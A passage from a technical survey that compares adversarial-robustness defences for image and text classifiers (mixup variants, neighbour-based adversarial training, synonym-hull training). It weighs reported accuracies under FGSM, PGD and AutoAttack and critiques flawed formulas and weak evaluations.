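On CIFAR-10, the clean error of an 18-layer network was 4.83% without mixing, 3.82% with ordinary mixup and 2.95% with manifold mixup. Manifold mixup's random choice of layer matters. When Verma and colleagues mixed only at one of the deeper layers, accuracy was about the same as with no mixing.

Manifold mixup can also make the features of each class vary in fewer directions. Two different pairs of images can produce the same mixed point with different labels, and the network cannot fit both. Reducing the variation within each class can avoid such conflicts. Verma and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, the loss can reach zero with each class confined to a subspace whose dimension is the layer's width minus the number of classes plus one (3 dimensions for a layer of 12 units and ten classes). In their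 measurements on MNIST, the variation of a class's features outside their main direction fell from 78.7 to 41.0 with manifold mixup, but only to 66.9 with ordinary mixup.

Compact classes should make a nearest-neighbour search more accurate, and on clean images they do. A kNN classifier using the CIFAR-10 network's features had an error of 6.09% after ordinary training, 5.54% after mixup and 5.16% after manifold mixup. Verma and colleagues did not test this classifier on adversarial examples.

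### One gradient step against many

Zhang, Cisse and colleagues tested mixup on ImageNet against FGSM and a ten-step iterative version of it. Both attacks could change each pixel value by up to 4 brightness levels. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Attack | Ordinary network | Mixup network |
|---|---|---|
| White-box FGSM | 9.3 | 24.8 |
| White-box iterative FGSM | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Black-box FGSM | 43.0 | 54.0 |
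| Black-box iterative FGSM | 42.7 | 59.1 |

"mixup: Beyond Empirical Risk Minimization" describes the mixup network as 2.7 times more robust than the ordinary network to white-box FGSM, but acknowledges that neither is robust to the iterative version of that attack. Under the iterative attack, the mixup network had slightly lower top-five accuracy than the ordinary one, at 4.2% compared with 6.6%.

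For the black-box tests, adversarial images were made on one ordinary network and tested on the mixup network and on a second ordinary network, which served as a control. Zhao and Cho's experiments lacked this control. The comparison still favours mixup somewhat, because two networks trained the same way probably share more weaknesses than two trained differently.

The results for manifold mixup look even better. The next table gives accuracy under white-box FGSM. Verma and colleagues took the figures for adversarial training from Mądry and colleagues.

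| | No mixing | Mixup | Manifold mixup | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 36.3 | 71.5 | 77.5 | 56.1 |
| SVHN | 21.5 | 57.0 | 65.9 | 72.8 |

On CIFAR-10, manifold mixup beats adversarial training by 21 points, but Verma and colleagues found that it gave no significant improvement under PGD. Pang, Xu and Zhu (2019) later tested ordinary mixup on CIFAR-10 in *Mixup Inference*, using an attack budget of 8/255. Their mixup network had an accuracy of 93.8% on clean images, 3.6% under ten steps of PGD and 3.1% under 200 steps.

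The collapse happens partly because mixup trains the network only along the lines between training images, as Verma and colleagues point out. An attacker can choose any other direction, and mixup does not directly constrain the network's output there. Moving along one of the lines would gain the attacker little. Suppose again that a colour value typically varies by a quarter of the full range. Two CIFAR-10 images are then about 20 apart in l2 distance, while a perturbation of 8/255 has a length of at most 1.74. An attacker who moved an image that far towards an image of another class would cover 9% of the distance, and a network that had learned mixup perfectly would still give the right label a probability of 91%.

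FGSM does not exploit this freedom well, because it relies on the gradient at the original image. For example, suppose an attacker can change two pixels by up to 1 unit each, and changes of a and b alter the loss by

0.1a + 0.1b − 2ab

At the original image, both slopes are 0.1, so FGSM raises both pixels by 1, and the loss falls by 1.8. Raising one pixel and lowering the other would have increased the loss by 2. PGD usually finds this better attack because it recomputes the slopes as it moves. At a = 0.2 and b = 0, the slope for b is −0.3, so PGD lowers that pixel. A network can therefore do well under FGSM merely because its gradient at the image poorly predicts how the loss changes farther away.

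Verma and colleagues checked for gradient masking by running PGD for 200 steps with no limit on the perturbation. Accuracy fell to 1% for mixup and 0% for manifold mixup, which they took as evidence that masking was not the main cause of their gains. The check shows that an iterative attack can still use the gradients, but not that a single gradient is informative, so the FGSM scores remain a poor measure of robustness.

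### What the mixup loss bounds

In *How Does Mixup Help With Robustness and Generalization?*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2020) try to explain why mixup resists one-step attacks. They consider two classes, where the sign of the network's single score, f(x), decides the label.

Their argument begins by removing the mixed labels. The loss is linear in the label, so training on a label of 70% cat and 30% dog has the same average effect as using "cat" 70% of the time and "dog" 30% of the time. Mixup is therefore equivalent to training on an image that has moved part of the way towards a random training image r but keeps its own label:

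x + (1 − λ)(r − x)

With α = 1, the image moves a third of the way on average, rather than half, because the image with the larger weight is more likely to supply the label.

If the training images average to zero, moving x towards random ones shrinks it by a third on average. In a network with only ReLU and max-pooling layers and no bias terms, shrinking x by a third also shrinks the score by a third. Mixup therefore penalises a network whose loss would rise a lot if the correct class's lead over the others shrank by a third.

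A one-step attacker with an l2 budget of η reduces the same lead by η‖∇f(x)‖, judging by the gradient at x. The two reductions are equal when

η = |f(x)| / (3‖∇f(x)‖)

By the theorem, the mixup loss is, to second order, at least as large as the average loss under an attack of this size. Zhang, Deng and colleagues use a slightly smaller attack size because they replace the length of each image with a lower bound for all images. Making the mixup loss small therefore also makes this approximate adversarial loss small.

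The proof assumes that the network already classifies every training example correctly, and it drops all terms beyond the second order from both losses. Zhang, Deng and colleagues compared the approximate mixup loss with the real one on the two-moons dataset, using logistic regression and a two-layer network, and found them close. These results give limited support for using the approximation with deep image classifiers, since moving a photograph a third of the way towards another is a large change.

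The attack budget in the theorem also depends on the network and the image. The ratio |f(x)|/‖∇f(x)‖ would be the distance from x to the decision boundary if the network were linear, and the theorem covers an attack that goes a third of that distance, which is very small when the boundary is close to the image. Zhang, Deng and colleagues tracked one part of this budget, the cosine of the angle between the gradient and the image, while training a small network on 100 random points in ten dimensions. The smallest value rose from 0.00002 to 0.061. With α = 1, the final value corresponds to a budget of about 2% of the length of the shortest input. Many points had much larger values, some above 0.8.

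Even if the approximations were exact, the bound would be loose. With two equally common classes and α = 1, half of all pairs combine different classes, and the uncertainty in their labels keeps the average mixup loss at 0.25 or more. A misclassified example has a loss of at least 0.69, so an attack could succeed on up to 36% of the training images with an average adversarial loss of 0.25.

These results do not cover PGD. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, and the proof treats the linear piece around x as if it extended over the attacker's whole budget. An iterative attack such as PGD can cross into other pieces, where the gradient is different. Zhang, Deng and colleagues claim robustness only to small attacks, which they associate with single-step methods. They left open whether combining mixup with adversarial training would help against PGD.

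### Mixing the input at test time

Pang and colleagues argue that directly classifying the input makes poor use of a mixup-trained network. Their method, mixup inference, mixes the input x with stored clean images before classifying it:

1. Draw a stored image x_s.
2. Classify the mixture λx + (1 − λ)x_s, with a fixed λ.
3. Repeat with new stored images, 30 times in their experiments, and average the predictions.

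If x contains a perturbation δ, each mixture contains only λδ. With λ = 0.5, a perturbation of 8/255 shrinks to 4/255. It is also added to a different image from the one the attacker designed it for.

The stored images can come from the class the network predicts for x or from the other classes. The second option, MI-OL, reduces support for the predicted class. This helps if an attack has succeeded, because the predicted class is then wrong, but it also weakens correct predictions and so lowers clean accuracy. A combined version compares the predictions before and after mixing with images from the predicted class, and applies MI-OL only if the comparison suggests an attack.

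Mixing shrinks the original image by the same factor as the perturbation, so it is not obvious why it should help. If the network were linear in the image and the perturbation, averaging would multiply all the original scores by λ and add the average scores of the stored images. With ten classes, MI-OL would add (1 − λ)/9 to every class except the predicted one. At λ = 0.5, this would undo an attack only if the wrong class led the right one by less than 11 percentage points. For larger gains, the effect of the perturbation must shrink faster than the perturbation itself. Pang and colleagues show that ten-step PGD attacks met this condition on average for 100 CIFAR-10 images.

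The table gives their CIFAR-10 accuracies in per cent at a perturbation size of 8/255. The attacker has access to the network but does not know about the mixing at test time. Interpolated adversarial training combines mixup with adversarial training.

| Defence | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixup | 93.8 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| Mixup, MI-OL | 83.9 | 26.1 | 18.3 |
| Mixup, combined version | 82.9 | 33.7 | 30.7 |
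| Mixup, random cropping and similar changes | 83.3 | 31.2 | 28.3 |
| Interpolated adversarial training | 89.7 | 46.7 | 42.5 |
| Interpolated adversarial training, random noise | 84.7 | 55.6 | 53.5 |
| Interpolated adversarial training, MI-OL | 84.2 | 64.5 | 63.3 |

With interpolated adversarial training, MI-OL raises accuracy by 21 points under the longest attack and lowers it by 5.5 points on clean images. Adding random noise to the input, which uses no stored images, raises accuracy under the same attack by 11 points, so much of MI-OL's gain comes from changing the input in a way the attacker did not expect. With ordinary mixup training, random cropping does better than MI-OL and nearly as well as the combined version.

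Mixing with stored images seems to need a network trained on mixtures. When Pang and colleagues applied MI-OL to an ordinary network, accuracy under a 200-step attack was 6.1%, compared with 18.3% for the mixup network.

They also tried an adaptive version of PGD that draws stored images at every step and averages the perturbations it computes for them. They concluded that mixup inference still improved robustness. They had expected adaptive attacks to be less effective because the stored images vary much more than random noise does. But mixing is simple arithmetic, so an attacker can compute its gradient exactly and needs to average only over the random draws.

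In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues circumvented thirteen defences, including mixup inference, even though its designers had tested it against an adaptive attack. The 63.3% therefore measures how well mixup inference works against an attacker who ignores the defence, and is not an estimate of its robust accuracy.

### Mixing within adversarial training

Mixup can also supplement adversarial training, in which case the adversarial training provides the protection against strong attacks. *Interpolated Adversarial Training* (2019) aims to recover some of the accuracy on clean images that adversarial training loses. At each step, it generates adversarial examples for a batch of images, then trains the network on mixtures of the clean images and on mixtures of the adversarial ones.

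On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, interpolated adversarial training substantially reduced the error on clean images while the networks stayed robust to the attacks in the experiments. When Pang and colleagues cited the work, its subtitle included the phrase "without sacrificing accuracy", which later became "without Sacrificing Too Much Accuracy". In Pang and colleagues' tests, the method's clean accuracy was 4 points below that of mixup alone. Its accuracy under attack fell by 4 points when PGD ran for 200 steps instead of 10, so short attacks overstate its robustness.

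In *Adversarial Vertex Mixup*, Lee, Lee and Yoon (2020) address a different weakness of adversarial training, the large gap between accuracy on training images and accuracy on test images. They attribute part of this gap to the network learning features of the adversarial training examples that do not carry over to new images. Their method extends each adversarial perturbation beyond its usual length, to a point they call the adversarial vertex, and trains the network on random points between the clean image and the vertex. The labels are soft, meaning the right class gets a target below 100% and the other classes share the rest.

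This differs from ordinary mixup because both ends of the line belong to the same image, and the line runs in a direction an attacker would choose. Lee and colleagues report significantly better robustness on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and Tiny ImageNet, with a smaller trade-off in clean accuracy. Their work appeared around the same time as AutoAttack. Testing with AutoAttack is especially important for this method because soft labels change the scale of a network's outputs, and Croce and Hein showed that this scale alone can cause PGD to miss adversarial examples.

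*Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021) cites earlier experiments in which plain mixup did not improve adversarial training that already used early stopping. During adversarial training, accuracy on attacked test images typically rises to a peak and then falls as the network overfits. Early stopping is a simple remedy that ends training at the peak. Mixup slowed the fall but did not raise the peak.

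In the same work, mixing became useful when combined with weight averaging, which means averaging the network's weights over many training steps and using the averaged network at test time. Weight averaging helps most when there is little overfitting, and mixup reduces overfitting, so the two work better together. CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one image into another instead of blending them, gave the largest gain. With CutMix, the averaged network's robust accuracy kept rising throughout training.

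A later version, *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (2021), reports that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 rose by 2.87 points from the previous best of 57.20%, to about 60.1%, without images from outside the training set. The evaluation included AutoAttack, so this small gain is better evidence than the 41 points that manifold mixup gained under FGSM. However, the gain requires adversarial training and weight averaging as well as mixing.

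The order of mixing and attacking also matters. *What Do Adversarially trained Neural Networks Focus* (2022) compares attacking images after mixing them with attacking them before. Mixing first gave more robustness but lower accuracy on clean images. The paper nevertheless concludes that using these methods directly cannot improve robustness. It suggests that mixup and CutMix make a network rely more on fine detail, while adversarially trained networks get their robustness mainly from coarser patterns. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the gain from CutMix and weight averaging, unless the averaging offsets the shift towards fine detail.

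### A recent test limited to weak attacks

Some researchers still test new forms of mixup only against weak attacks. In *Region Mixup*, Saha and Garain (2024) divide each image into a grid of 2 × 2 tiles and mix each tile with the matching tile of a different image, using a separate λ for each. The label is the average of the four mixed labels. The main aim is to improve clean accuracy, which was 96.2% on CIFAR-10, compared with 95.9% for ordinary mixup.

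They also tested robustness with white-box FGSM and the gradient-free Square Attack, which they limited to 100 queries instead of the 5,000 used in AutoAttack. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over three training runs.

| | CutMix | Mixup | Region mixup |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, FGSM | 36.2 | 52.4 | 59.0 |
| CIFAR-10, Square Attack | 31.8 | 52.2 | 51.4 |
| CIFAR-100, FGSM | 13.1 | 18.6 | 22.8 |
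| CIFAR-100, Square Attack | 10.5 | 20.0 | 18.7 |

Region mixup beats ordinary mixup under FGSM but does slightly worse under Square Attack. Its lead on CIFAR-10 under FGSM is uncertain because the results varied by 5 to 7 points between runs. Saha and Garain say they left out PGD because it is so strong that any improvement would have little practical relevance. In other words, they did not expect the gains to survive an iterative attack.

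Such tests also do not predict which method will help adversarial training. CutMix scores lowest in all four rows of the table, but it gave the largest improvement when combined with adversarial training and weight averaging.

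## Can neighbours be used during training instead of at test time?

Mixup needs no stored examples at test time, but it picks its training pairs at random. Other methods look up an example's neighbours during training and use them to change the loss. If the trained network doesn't need neighbours at test time, an attacker has no neighbour search to fool, and researchers can test the network like any other, including with AutoAttack.

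### Removing the projection onto a neighbour

Singh, Subramanyam and colleagues (2025), in *Nearest Neighbor Projection Removal Adversarial Training*, add a neighbour search to adversarial training. Their method, NNPRAT for short, appeared in an IEEE journal in 2026. They argue that adversarial training leaves the features of different classes too close together, so that a small perturbation can carry an image from one class to another. Their remedy is to remove from each image's vector the part it shares with its closest competitor. For each batch of 128 images, the method works as follows:

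1. PGD creates an adversarial version of each image.
2. The network computes a vector z for each clean and each adversarial image.
3. For each adversarial image, a search through the batch finds the closest vector n that belongs to another class.
4. The method subtracts a "projection", calculated from z and n, from the vectors of both versions of the image.
5. It computes the classification loss from the corrected vectors and updates the network's weights.

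The neighbour search takes little compute because it covers only the current batch. Training produces an ordinary network, with no correction to apply at test time. In their theoretical analysis, Singh and colleagues define z as the network's raw output, with one score per class, although they call it a feature.

Their evidence that the classes overlap is a plot of ten MNIST digits, each with its ten nearest neighbours from other classes. Most of a digit's neighbours come from a single class, such as eights around a five. But the search they describe leaves out the digit's own class, so the plot can't show whether other classes are closer to it than its own.

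### The printed formula only rescales the input's vector

The correction in the paper is

z̃ = z − λ · (z · n / ‖z‖²) · z

where λ sets its strength. The expression in brackets is a single number, so the formula multiplies z by a number and never subtracts anything in the direction of n. To remove the component of z along the neighbour, the formula would have to be

z̃ = z − λ · (z · n / ‖n‖²) · n

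The printed formula seems to swap the two vectors. It subtracts the projection of the neighbour onto the input instead of the projection of the input onto the neighbour. The pseudocode divides by ‖z‖ where the formula divides by ‖z‖². The table applies each version to z = (3, 1) and n = (1, 2) with λ = 1. The image belongs to the first class, and the last column shows how far that class's score is ahead.

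| Version | Result | Lead of the right class |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | (3, 1) | 2 |
| Equation in the paper | (1.5, 0.5) | 1 |
| Pseudocode in the paper | (−1.74, −0.58) | −1.16 |
| Removing the component along the neighbour | (2, −1) | 3 |

The printed equation and true projection removal have opposite effects on training here. The equation's rescaling halves the correct class's lead, which raises the loss and makes the example harder. True removal subtracts a vector that favours the other class, which increases the lead and makes the example easier. The pseudocode reverses the order of the classes.

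These differences almost vanish at the strength used in the experiments, λ = 0.001. If z and n have similar lengths, the equation shrinks z by at most about 0.1%. With two classes and a lead of 3, this lowers the probability of the right class from 95.26% to 95.24%. The pseudocode's correction grows with the length of n, but even for vectors of length 10 it shrinks z by at most 1%. Training might still push the two vectors apart, since the loss depends slightly on n, but this effect is also proportional to λ.

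Singh and colleagues offer a proof that the correction makes the network more stable. They treat the rescaled output as if a smaller last-layer matrix had produced it, and conclude that the layer's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which it can stretch a distance, is multiplied by about 1 − λ. With λ = 0.001, this reduces the constant by only 0.1%. The scaling factor also differs from image to image, so no single matrix describes the corrected layer. Even if the factor were the same for every image, it would shrink the gaps between the class scores by the same proportion as the effect of a perturbation, so an attacker would need exactly the same perturbation as before.

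Two other formulas don't match the description. The PGD step has a minus sign, which would lower the loss instead of raising it. This is probably a misprint, since training on such images would be unlikely to produce a robust network. The printed training loss adds the loss on adversarial images to β times the loss on clean images, with β = 6 on CIFAR-10, so clean images would carry six times the weight of adversarial ones. Elsewhere, Singh and colleagues describe β as the weight of a regulariser and say they built the method into MART, an existing form of adversarial training, so the code may compute something different from the printed loss. According to the paper, the supplementary material includes the code, which would show which formulas produced the results.

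### NNPRAT's scores

The table gives accuracy in per cent at an l-infinity budget of 8/255. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between the predictions for clean and adversarial images, and MART puts extra emphasis on images that the network misclassifies. Squeeze training also uses perturbations that lower the loss. SCARL uses the meanings of the class names. All columns are for ResNet-18 except the last, which is for the larger WideResNet-34-10.

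| Method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, PGD (20 steps) | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack | SVHN, AutoAttack | CIFAR-10, larger network, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 82.78 | 51.30 | 47.63 | 24.60 | 45.96 | – |
| TRADES | 82.41 | 52.76 | 49.37 | 24.71 | 49.51 | 52.94 |
| MART | 80.70 | 54.02 | 47.49 | 25.13 | 44.98 | 51.10 |
| Squeeze training | 83.10 | 54.62 | 50.50 | 25.61 | 50.54 | 53.54 |
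| SCARL | 80.67 | 54.24 | 50.45 | 25.82 | – | – |
| NNPRAT | 81.26 | 54.82 | 49.14 | 26.31 | 48.35 | 51.33 |

NNPRAT has the highest PGD score on CIFAR-10, but under AutoAttack it is behind TRADES, squeeze training and SCARL. On the larger network, it beats TRADES by 1.75 points under PGD and trails it by 1.61 under AutoAttack. Part of its lead under PGD therefore reflects a weakness of that attack. The choice of checkpoint may also add to the lead, because Singh and colleagues report the version of each network that did best under PGD.

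NNPRAT has the best AutoAttack score only on CIFAR-100, where it is half a point above SCARL. It also beats MART under AutoAttack in all four comparisons, by 0.2 to 3.4 points. On Tiny ImageNet, where PGD was the only attack tested, it leads MART by half a point on ResNet-18. On the larger network, it trails MART by 0.3 points under attack and 4 points on clean images.

The correction probably does not cause the gains over MART. Singh and colleagues varied λ from 0.1 down to 0.0001 on CIFAR-10, and accuracy under PGD stayed between 54.14% and 54.82%, always above MART's 54.02%. If the correction caused the gain, making it a thousand times weaker should have removed most of it. They do not report accuracy for λ = 0, the obvious control. They also took the other methods' scores from earlier papers, so small differences in training could account for a lead of one or two points.

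They report that the method separates the classes better. For attacked CIFAR-100 images, the silhouette score rose from −0.008 to 0.009. This score runs from −1 to 1 and is positive when examples are closer to their own class than to the nearest other class. Both values are almost zero, so the classes still overlap heavily.

On CIFAR-100, NNPRAT's accuracy is higher under 100 steps of PGD (32.34%) than under 20 (31.55%), a difference of 79 images in a test set of 10,000. More steps should make the attack stronger, and for every other method with both scores, on all three datasets, accuracy falls as the number of steps rises. An attack that keeps the most damaging image it has found can't get worse with more steps from the same starting point. The two figures might come from different starting points or different versions of the network, or one might be a misprint. PGD might also work poorly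 on this network, although other attacks still succeed (accuracy under AutoAttack is 26.31%). The paper does not comment on the discrepancy.

### A smooth neighbour loss for attack and training

A network can also learn to keep attacked images close to the right neighbours. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *ASK*, do this with the adversarial soft kNN loss, which replaces the hard vote with a smooth function of distance. For an image and a chosen layer, they find the K nearest training examples of every class separately. If d_c is the average distance to the examples of class c, the attack uses

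S_c = exp(−d_c / τ)  loss = −log(S_y / Σ_c S_c)

where y is the right class and the constant τ controls how sharply the loss favours the closest class. (They also use a version with cosine similarity instead of distance.)

Suppose the average distances to three classes are 2, 3 and 4, and τ is 1. The right class, at distance 2, has a share of 0.67, and the loss is 0.41. If an attacker makes the first two distances equal at 2.5, the share falls to 0.45 and the loss rises to 0.80. The loss has a usable gradient even before any neighbour changes, so the attacker can run PGD on it directly.

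Wang and colleagues used the attack on DkNN, with five neighbours and features from an adversarially trained VGG16 network. In the white-box version, the attacker knows the weights, the stored examples, the number of neighbours and the layers that vote. Not knowing the layers made little difference. When only the fourth of the network's five blocks voted, attacking the third and fourth reduced accuracy to 37.1%, while attacking the fourth alone reduced it to 36.7%.

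The attack mostly fails on images that are deep inside their own class. Of the images on which it failed, 87% had all 50 nearest neighbours in one class, compared with only 23% of those on which it succeeded.

Wang and colleagues train on two adversarial versions of each image, one that maximises the usual classification loss and one that maximises the soft kNN loss. The network minimises the sum of the two losses, with the soft kNN loss measured at the fourth block, so it learns to keep attacked images near examples of their own class. To save time, they draw the neighbours from a small reference batch instead of the whole training set. The table gives DkNN's percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an l-infinity budget of 8/255.

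| Blocks that vote | Adversarial training, 2019 gradient attack | Adversarial training, *AdvKnn* attack | Adversarial training, soft kNN attack | Soft kNN training, soft kNN attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third | 60.7 | 58.9 | 35.1 | 42.7 |
| Fourth | 50.8 | 50.5 | 36.7 | 43.6 |
| Both | 54.9 | 54.1 | 41.0 | 45.9 |

The soft kNN attack lowers accuracy by 13 to 26 points more than the older attacks. As in the 2020 re-evaluation of kNN defences, much of the apparent robustness came from weak attacks. Wang and colleagues did not compare their attack with the stronger one from that re-evaluation, which updates the neighbours as the image changes. Their attack keeps the neighbours it finds for the original image, so a better attack may lower accuracy further.

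Soft kNN training improves accuracy by 5 to 8 points under the attack it was designed for. Running that attack for 100 steps instead of 20 lowers accuracy for the fourth block only from 43.6% to 42.9%, so a lack of steps does not explain the result. The soft nearest neighbour loss, an earlier training loss and the closest alternative, reaches 41.7% on the fourth block, about 2 points less than soft kNN training.

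The training also helps the network when it classifies images without neighbours. Under PGD at 8/255, its accuracy was 40.4%, compared with 31.7% for adversarial training. This is the most useful result for a defence that uses neighbours only in training, but the baseline is weak because Wang and colleagues trained it at 4/255, half the budget of the test. Ordinary adversarial training scores 51.3% in the table from Singh and colleagues, although on a different network. The reported tests of the network without neighbours use PGD rather than AutoAttack.

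Wang and colleagues also prove that a low soft kNN loss implies high mutual information between the attacked image and its right-class neighbours, meaning that each reveals a lot about the other. This gives defenders a reason to minimise the loss. The proof gives weaker support to Wang and colleagues' claim that the attack should work without knowing which layers the defence uses in its vote, because raising the loss lowers a lower bound on the mutual information but may not lower the mutual information itself.

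### Adversarial examples as stored neighbours

Three of the same researchers, Wang, Chen and Hero, combined adversarial training with a neighbour search at test time in *Deep Adversarially-Enhanced k-Nearest Neighbors* (2021). They first found that DkNN gives almost no protection on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, where ten steps of PGD reduced its accuracy to 0.06%. They then trained the network on adversarial examples and stored an adversarial copy of every training image, with the correct label, alongside the original.

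To classify an input, the method holds two votes at each chosen layer, one among the nearest clean examples and one among the nearest adversarial ones. The closer group counts for more:

weight of the adversarial vote = exp(d_clean) / (exp(d_clean) + exp(d_adv))

Here d_clean and d_adv are the input's distances from the two groups. If they are 3 and 2, the adversarial vote has a weight of 0.73 and the clean vote 0.27. If 80% of the adversarial neighbours are cats but only 40% of the clean ones are, "cat" gets 0.73 × 0.8 + 0.27 × 0.4, or about 0.69, and is the predicted class. An attacked input should be closer to other attacked images, so the labels of those images should be more reliable.

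The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent. The attack is ten steps of PGD at 8/255.

| Method | Clean | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 92.24 | 0.06 |
| DkNN, ordinary network | 91.78 | 0.06 |
| Adversarially trained network | 85.56 | 31.62 |
| DkNN, ordinary network, adversarial copies | 85.96 | 13.10 |
| DkNN, adversarially trained network | 79.90 | 46.66 |
| DkNN, adversarially trained network, adversarial copies | 78.44 | 50.48 |

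The stored adversarial copies add about 4 points when the network is adversarially trained. Replacing that network's own output with a neighbour vote adds more, 15 points. But PGD maximises the network's classification loss, which the vote does not use, so the attack targets the adversarially trained network and only transfers to the vote.

*ASK* indicates roughly how much this matters. It tests DkNN on the same type of network, with the same training budget and the same two blocks, and its plain network has almost the same accuracy under PGD, at 31.65%. There, an attack on the vote reduced DkNN's accuracy to 41.0%, about 6 points below the 46.66% in the table. Wang, Chen and Hero report no vote-aware attack on the version with adversarial copies, so 50.48% is probably too high. It is also no better than the 51.3% that Singh and colleagues list for adversarial training on ResNet-18, which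 has 4 points higher clean accuracy and needs no neighbours.

On MNIST, the full method scored 68.3% at a budget of 80/255, compared with 62.3% for the adversarially trained network. Wang, Chen and Hero left other types of attack to future work.

### Hulls of synonyms

Text classifiers use neighbours and convex hulls differently. An attacker replaces words with synonyms, because a word can't be changed by a tiny amount. For instance, replacing a few words in a positive film review might make the classifier label it negative, although a reader would notice no change in meaning. Each word may have several substitutes, and the attacker can combine them freely. In *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021) put the average number of combinations for an IMDB review at 6¹⁰⁸, far too many to train on one by one.

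A text network first turns each word into a vector. The vectors of a word and its permitted synonyms form the corners of a convex hull, which takes the place of the perturbation budget because it contains the attacker's choices. The classifier has to give the right label for every combination of points, one from each word's hull, so that no permitted substitution can succeed. In the retrieval defences for images, by contrast, the hull approximates clean data near the input, and the defence moves the input into it.

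A hull fits the permitted words more tightly than the shapes earlier methods used. Suppose a word's vector is (0,0) and its synonyms are at (2,0) and (0,1). The hull is a triangle with an area of 1. The smallest axis-aligned box containing all three points has an area of 2, and the smallest circle centred on the word that contains both synonyms has an area of 12.6. The difference grows quickly with the number of dimensions. A smaller set makes training easier because the network does not have to resist changes that no synonym could cause.

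Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble*, train on random points of the hull. They replace each word's vector with a weighted average of its synonyms' vectors, drawing the weights from a Dirichlet distribution, which gives random weights that sum to one. The distribution's parameters control whether the points tend to fall near single words or near the middle of the hull. If all the parameters equal 1, the weights are drawn uniformly, as in Zhao and Cho's local mixup.

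Training then takes several gradient steps from each random point to increase the loss. The steps change the mixing weights through a softmax, so the search never leaves the hull. The network trains on all the points along the way.

At test time, the method draws 16 random versions of the text from the hulls around its words, classifies each, and averages the predictions with the diversity-based weights from Dubey and colleagues. But the attacker may already have replaced a word. If "good" has become "fine", the method draws from the synonyms of "fine", which might include "delicate", a word that is not a synonym of "good". Zhou and colleagues therefore train on a larger hull that also includes the synonyms of synonyms. Without the larger hull, accuracy under their strongest attack fell by 45 points.

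Dong and colleagues also describe a point in the hull by softmax weights, but instead of sampling, they search for the worst point by adjusting the weights over ten gradient steps. Most points in the hull correspond to no real word, so they add a penalty on the entropy of the weights, which is large when the weights are spread out. The entropy is 0.69 for two equal weights and 0.20 for weights of 0.95 and 0.05. The penalty steers the search towards the corners of the hull, where the real substitutions are. On IMDB, adding the penalty raised accuracy under one attack from 61.6% to 75.7%.

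Both groups tested an LSTM, a network that reads a text word by word, on IMDB reviews. The PWWS attack replaces the most influential words first. The genetic attack keeps a population of altered texts and recombines the most successful ones. In these tests, it also used a language model to exclude words that did not fit the context. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Training | Clean | PWWS | Genetic attack |
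|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, from Zhou and colleagues | 89.8 | 0.2 | 2.1 |
| Random synonyms, from Zhou and colleagues | 89.7 | 37.7 | 40.5 |
| Box around the synonyms, from Zhou and colleagues | 76.8 | 72.2 | 64.7 |
| Box around the synonyms, from Dong and colleagues | 76.8 | 59.6 | 64.7 |
| Random points and gradient steps in the hull (Zhou and colleagues) | 88.2 | 82.3 | 80.5 |
| Worst point in the hull (Dong and colleagues) | 82.5 | 77.1 | 79.0 |

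Both hull methods beat the box under both attacks and on clean texts. The low scores for random synonyms show that seeing some substitutions in training is not enough against an attacker who searches for the worst ones. The PWWS scores of the two hull methods aren't comparable, because the box method scores 72.2% in one paper and 59.6% in the other. The versions of the attack or the trained networks must differ.

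Dong and colleagues' method also changes the word vectors. A new LSTM trained in the ordinary way with these vectors reached 73.4% accuracy under the genetic attack, compared with 7.9% with standard vectors. Much of the robustness is therefore in the first layer, probably because training has moved synonyms closer together. On BERT, a larger network, the method raised accuracy under the genetic attack from 16.4% to 70.2% but lowered clean accuracy from 92.2% to 77.5%.

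### When the attacker uses other synonyms

In these experiments, the defender trained on the same list of synonyms that the attacker used. *Searching for an Effective Defender* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2021) removed this advantage by giving attacker and defender different lists. The group, which included three of the researchers behind the Dirichlet method, trained all the defences on BERT and ran three attacks, which could choose among up to 50 substitutes for a word. They limited the changes to 30% of the words in AG News, a collection of short news articles, and 10% in IMDB. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with results under the TextFooler attack.

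| Training | AG News, clean | AG News, attacked | IMDB, clean | IMDB, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.5 | 19.1 | 92.1 | 10.3 |
| Zhou and colleagues | 93.9 | 28.7 | 90.4 | 28.0 |
| Dong and colleagues | 92.3 | 28.2 | 87.8 | 19.4 |
| FreeLB++ | 95.1 | 51.5 | 93.2 | 45.3 |

The hull methods still help, but their scores are far below the 70% to 90% reported in the original papers. A hull covers only the words on the defender's list, so the network has not been trained to handle words the attacker picks from outside that list.

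Li and colleagues measured this effect on AG News by giving the defender the attacker's list. Accuracy under TextFooler rose from 28.7% to 44.9% for Zhou and colleagues' method, and from 28.2% to 39.0% for Dong and colleagues' method. Not knowing the list therefore explains a large part of the weakness, but even with matching lists, both methods mislabelled more than half of the texts. The stronger attack, the larger choice of substitutes and the different network may account for the rest.

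FreeLB++, Li and colleagues' own method, uses no synonyms. This form of adversarial training moves the word vectors in whatever direction raises the loss and limits only the number and size of the steps. It did better than both hull methods under TextFooler, even when those methods had the attacker's list. Under BERT-Attack, which uses BERT to suggest substitutes, the Dirichlet method was slightly ahead of FreeLB++ on AG News (42.4% vs 41.8%) but well behind on IMDB (27.0% vs 39.9%).

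All of these attacks search for substitutions by querying the model. *TextGrad* (2022) describes a gradient-based attack and reports that it had the highest success rate in every test against robustly trained text models. Scores under the older attacks therefore probably overstate how well such models withstand an attacker with access to their weights.

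## How do the defences compare on accuracy, robustness and cost?

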